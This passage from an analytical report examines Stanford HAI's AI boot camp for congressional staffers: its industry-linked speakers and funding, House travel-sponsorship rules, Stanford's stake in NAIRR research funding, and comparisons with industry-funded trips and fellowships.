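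The bill's main difficulty has been getting a vote of the full House or Senate, which depends heavily on party leaders. Aides to both the Speaker and the Democratic leader attended the 2024 boot camp, a month before House Science first approved the bill, but the House did not pass it that year. This is only weak evidence against an indirect effect, since leaders can leave a bill off the schedule for many reasons, including cost and lack of time.

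Among individual members, Booker is the most plausible case. His aide Rashan Colbert led the senator's work on technology and was on the August 2022 list, eleven months before Booker sponsored the bill. Colbert covered the relevant subject, unlike Heinrich's aide, and was listed for a class that met before the bill existed, unlike Eshoo's. But HAI also briefed Booker's office during the year before that boot camp, so Colbert may already have known about NAIRR. A researcher could ask him when he first heard of it and whether anything he learned at Stanford affected his advice to Booker.

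## What do critics say about universities and technology companies teaching Congress?

The main published criticism of the boot camp itself is that it is too close to the technology industry. Most other critics object to industry-funded trips and policy jobs in general, and only some of their criticism applies to Stanford. HAI also has its own interest, because it wants Congress to spend more on academic research and says so to the staffers it teaches.

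### The Washington Post report

In August 2023 Nitasha Tiku wrote in the Washington Post that the boot camp was "inextricably tied to industry", according to the excerpt in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press*. She cited its speakers and donors. Fei-Fei Li, one of the speakers, had worked at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board. James Manyika of Google was interviewed on stage, and executives from Meta and Anthropic spoke in the final session, on industry's role in AI policy. HAI's donors included Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, whose start-up Inflection AI had released a chatbot that May.

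Besides being a guest, Manyika was on HAI's advisory council, according to the 2023 agenda released by the Clerk of the House.

Tiku also spoke to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had advised the White House on science and technology. He argued that lawmakers cannot understand AI's dangers without hearing from the people it harms, according to a retelling of her article, *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*. Advocacy organisations, watchdogs and other non-profits try to present that view but have fewer resources than technology companies.

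Venkatasubramanian's criticism is the stronger one because it would hold even if every company speaker were completely fair. A staffer could learn at Stanford exactly how a hiring algorithm works without ever meeting anyone who lost a job because of one.

Russell Wald's reply was mostly about funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, paid for most of the 2023 course, and Wald said his policy division takes no corporate funding, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*. In VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, he repeated that HAI wants to give staffers tools for thinking, not instructions. He agreed that staffers can also learn about AI from Microsoft or Google, but said Microsoft is "ultimately going to be a product lab", while Stanford can draw on professors from many fields.

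The funding rule protects the course in one way, since no company can threaten to stop paying for it after an unwelcome lecture. But the rule covers only Wald's division. HAI as a whole has research partnerships with industry, and Vanessa Parli, whose job includes managing them, moderated the business panel in 2026. The rule also doesn't cover who gets invited to speak, and most of Tiku's evidence was about those invitations.

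During the 2023 business panel, a House Republican legislative director asked what AI companies should do about misinformation before the 2024 election. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that briefings from the FBI or intelligence agencies could help companies spot manipulation. Having companies there was useful because the staffer could question one directly. But Clark's suggestion gave part of the job to the government, and a panellist from a watchdog group might have pressed him on what Anthropic would do without any briefings.

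### Who taught in 2026

The 2026 agenda can be used to check how far these criticisms still apply. It had 40 speakers: 36 from Stanford, four from companies and none from civil society. This count covers everyone Stanford HAI listed as a speaker, except people who only moderated, and classifies each person by the first affiliation in their biography.

The four company speakers were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sarah Guo of the venture capital firm Conviction, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Andy Song of Google DeepMind. They appeared in only two sessions, which took up about a tenth of the scheduled time, including dinners.

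The count of zero civil society speakers depends on how Deborah Raji is classified. She spoke on governance and was about to join HAI, but still held a fellowship at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups. Counting her by that fellowship would give civil society one speaker in 40. HAI had promised "civil society pioneers" in its welcome note, so Venkatasubramanian's complaint fits the 2026 course well.

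Counting by first affiliation also hides some industry ties. Six of the Stanford speakers had company roles as well, according to their biographies.

| Stanford speaker | Subject of their session | Company role |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | US-led innovation (keynote dinner) | Co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, an AI company |
| Condoleezza Rice | US-led innovation (keynote dinner) | Director of C3.ai, an AI software company |
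| John Hennessy | New developments in AI (closing talk) | Chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| H.-S. Philip Wong | Computing power and chips | Advisory chief scientist of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Risk | Part-time work with Google's Brain team |
| Amy Zegart | National security | Director of Kratos, a defence company |

Koyejo's entry may be out of date, since Google merged the Brain team into Google DeepMind in 2023. If it is right, ten of the 40 speakers had a current company role.

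Industry was most prominent at the keynote dinner. Wald moderated a discussion between Huang, Li and Rice, who all had company roles, about how to build the chips and other technology behind AI in the United States. Nvidia sells those chips, so Huang had a large financial interest in the policies they discussed. The previous year, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, appeared with Li, Rice and Wald.

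The business panel was also one-sided. Perault runs AI policy for Andreessen Horowitz. Moore (2025) reported in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that the firm had joined OpenAI in pledging money to a $100 million political fund to prevent stricter AI regulation. The other two panellists were an investor in AI start-ups and a Google DeepMind executive. HAI had described the session as a chance to "think critically" about AI's consequences for society, but the panel had no consumer advocate or union official to help with that.

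Staffers did hear from critics of the industry in other sessions. Rob Reich, who spoke on governance, co-wrote *System Error*, a book about where large technology companies went wrong. He spent 2024–25 advising the government's AI Safety Institute. Raji studies how to hold the makers of AI systems legally accountable. Privacy researcher Jennifer King spoke about data. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies government attempts to weaken encryption, spoke about law. Koyejo shared the risk session with Mykel Kochenderfer, an expert on aircraft safety.

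"Inextricably tied to industry" therefore seems too strong for the classroom teaching, most of which came from academics with no current company role in their biographies, but it fairly describes the evening events. HAI would also struggle to find leading AI researchers who have never worked with a company, and it prints speakers' roles in the booklet, which lets staffers judge for themselves.

None of this shows that the course makes staffers friendlier to industry. The lottery proposed earlier could test that if the questions also covered opinions, such as whether powerful AI models should need government approval before release. If attendees moved towards the companies' position and rejected applicants did not, Tiku's concern would have much better support.

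### Who pays

HAI's annual report lists 83.5 per cent of its $36.2 million income in 2025, or about $30 million, as gifts and other income. That category does not separate company money from donations by individuals or foundations, so the figure does not measure how much HAI depends on industry.

Bringing 25 staffers to Stanford for the boot camp would cost about $40,000 at 2024 prices, or roughly 0.1 per cent of HAI's annual income. HAI could easily pay this without corporate help. But the course also relies on resources outside the travel budget, above all professors' time, and donors to the wider institute help to provide them.

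Stanford's post-trip filing for 2023 lists only HAI as paying for the trip or giving in-kind support. That is consistent with the McGovern Foundation having given HAI most of the money, but a reader of that line alone would not learn of the foundation's role. In the 2026 welcome note, HAI's leaders thank the speakers and staff but no donors. HAI could address much of the concern about funding by listing the course's donors and how much each gave in the booklet.

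### The travel rules

House rules let private organisations pay for staff trips, with conditions. No registered lobbyist or foreign agent may help finance the trip. Sponsors must state whether they have accepted outside money for it and name anyone else helping to pay. After the trip, the staffer's boss must confirm that it would not look like a use of public office for private gain.

Universities face fewer restrictions than other sponsors that employ lobbyists. The table lists the differences in the 2024 sponsor form, which Stanford HAI completed for that year's course.

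| Condition on the form | Other sponsor with a lobbyist | US university |
|---|---|---|
| Length of event | One day | No such limit |
| Hotel stay | One night, or two with an explanation | No such limit |
| Lobbyists' part in organising the trip | Minimal | No such limit |
| Lobbyists travelling with staff | Forbidden | Rule does not apply |
| Signatory must be an officer of the sponsor | Yes | Rule does not apply |

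A technology company with its own lobbyists therefore could not offer staffers the three-day, three-night trip that Stanford does. The exception for universities makes sense if they mainly teach and have little at stake in what Congress decides, but it is harder to defend when a university also wants federal money for the subject it teaches staffers about.

The trips are not luxurious. Stanford paid $1,617.89 for one House staffer's trip in 2024: $515.99 for an economy flight, $117.90 for ground transport, $735 for three nights in a hotel and $249 for meals. It had estimated $2,194. The 2023 trip cost $1,850.61 per person on the same basis.

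Few staffers would change their view of a bill in return for an economy flight and a $245 hotel room. If the trip does influence them, it is more likely to do so through the contacts they make there, which cost disclosures don't measure.

### Stanford's own interest

HAI's leaders recommend a policy to the people they teach. In their 2026 welcome note, James Landay, Li and Wald told staffers that lasting leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". They added that decades of publicly funded research had made today's most advanced systems possible. Stanford, a large research university, would expect to receive some of any new money.

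Li made a similar case to Nuwer (2026) in *Fei-Fei Li*, saying that federal investment in science had not increased for many years and that computing power, data and talent were rapidly becoming concentrated in private companies. She considered this unsustainable in the long run, although she thought American science was still the healthiest in the world.

Wald has gone further and campaigned for a particular bill, which could give Stanford's own researchers computing power. His article "We Must Pass the Create AI Act" is dated 7 August 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald*. That year's boot camp opened the same day, and Wald gave the welcome.

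Wald's statement that HAI does not tell staffers what to do is only partly right. That year's programme had no session on the bill, so he may well have kept his campaigning out of the classroom. But staffers could easily have found the article, and he was not a neutral host while he was publicly urging Congress to pass the bill.

There are good replies to this criticism. HAI makes its case openly, and a claim about research funding can be true even if the person making it would benefit. Universities and companies also sometimes want different things. For example, companies may prefer light regulation, while academics may want access to the data needed to study companies' products. A staffer who mostly hears from company lobbyists could get a useful second opinion at Stanford.

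Nearly everyone on the programme works for an institution that would benefit from more public funding for AI research. HAI could improve the balance more by inviting one economist who doubts that this funding is good value, or one scientist from another field who would rather see the money spent in their own field, than by repeating that the course is neutral.

NAIRR also complicates the idea that universities are a counterweight to industry, because companies supplied part of the pilot's resources. If the government met most of the demand by renting from big cloud companies, public money would strengthen the firms that already have the most computing power. Researchers would get used to those firms' systems and might find it hard to switch.

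NAIRR's defenders can reply that these companies have the computers researchers need now, and that building public ones takes years. Academic centres, not companies, will run its operations. Donated computing costs taxpayers nothing, although it gives the donor a way to attract future customers. How serious the problem becomes depends on how much of the computing companies provide and on what terms. Stanford and the cloud companies could both gain from NAIRR, so staffers can't assume they will always act as a check on each other.

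### Other trips and policy jobs

Critics of sponsored travel are often concerned with trips more commercial than a university course. Moore looked at trips that congressional staff took in August 2025, including conferences and tours involving Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX, and found that the agendas typically lacked balance from watchdog groups. HAI's 2026 agenda also lacked this balance, but it included 30 Stanford speakers whose biographies listed no current company role.

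For comparison, the ITI Institute, a technology trade association's non-profit, took a dozen staffers to Austin, Texas, in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. The association and its members were lobbying for a federal law that would override state AI rules.

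Four days after the staffers returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would stop states from enacting new AI regulations for three years and require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. The association praised the draft, and a policy lawyer at the watchdog group Public Citizen attacked it for taking away states' power to respond to real harms.

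The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence that the trip shaped the draft, because 269 pages would take longer than four days to write. The trip could more easily have affected which changes committee staff later decided to support.

The Austin trip lasted three days even though sponsors with lobbyists may hold only one-day events. This is probably because the restriction applies to the organisation sponsoring the trip. A trade association that employs lobbyists can have a separate non-profit that employs none, and the non-profit can offer a longer visit. If so, the universities' exemption gives them less of an advantage than it first appears, because industry can get much the same freedom.

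The boot camp covers a much wider range of subjects than the Austin trip and has far fewer company speakers, and a trade association does not choose the speakers. But both programs can reach the same offices. Representative Ted Lieu's legislative director went to Austin in May, and the aide who covers AI for him attended the Stanford boot camp in August. Offices like his already have plenty of chances to hear from Google and Nvidia. Stanford would add more by giving its few outside speaking slots to people staffers seldom meet, such as workers and patients affected by AI.

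Outside funders can also place experts in Congress for much longer than three days. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI specialists in congressional offices, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. One of them was Wagstaff (2025), a former NASA machine-learning researcher, who interviewed on 15 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. Another came from Stanford, and a third had worked for Microsoft and Meta.

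The companies say they play no part in choosing such fellows, and Congress clearly needed the expertise. But a fellow can spend a year inside a congressional office and help write a bill, so outside influence is a greater worry with the fellowships than with the boot camp.

Philanthropic funding raises similar questions in the executive branch. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Ben Buchanan, a researcher at the center, joined the Biden administration while Georgetown continued to pay his salary, which the government reimbursed every month. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. The case is better evidence that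 a donor can build up a group of experts whom governments later hire than that a donor paid for a particular decision.

Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild its own technical staff. Its in-house research body, the Office of Technology Assessment, advised lawmakers on new technology until 1995, when Republicans under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it. A revived office would answer to Congress and would have no products to sell or research grants to seek, though it would need protection from party politics, given how the last one ended. Unlike a yearly course, it could also answer a staffer's question in the week a bill came up.
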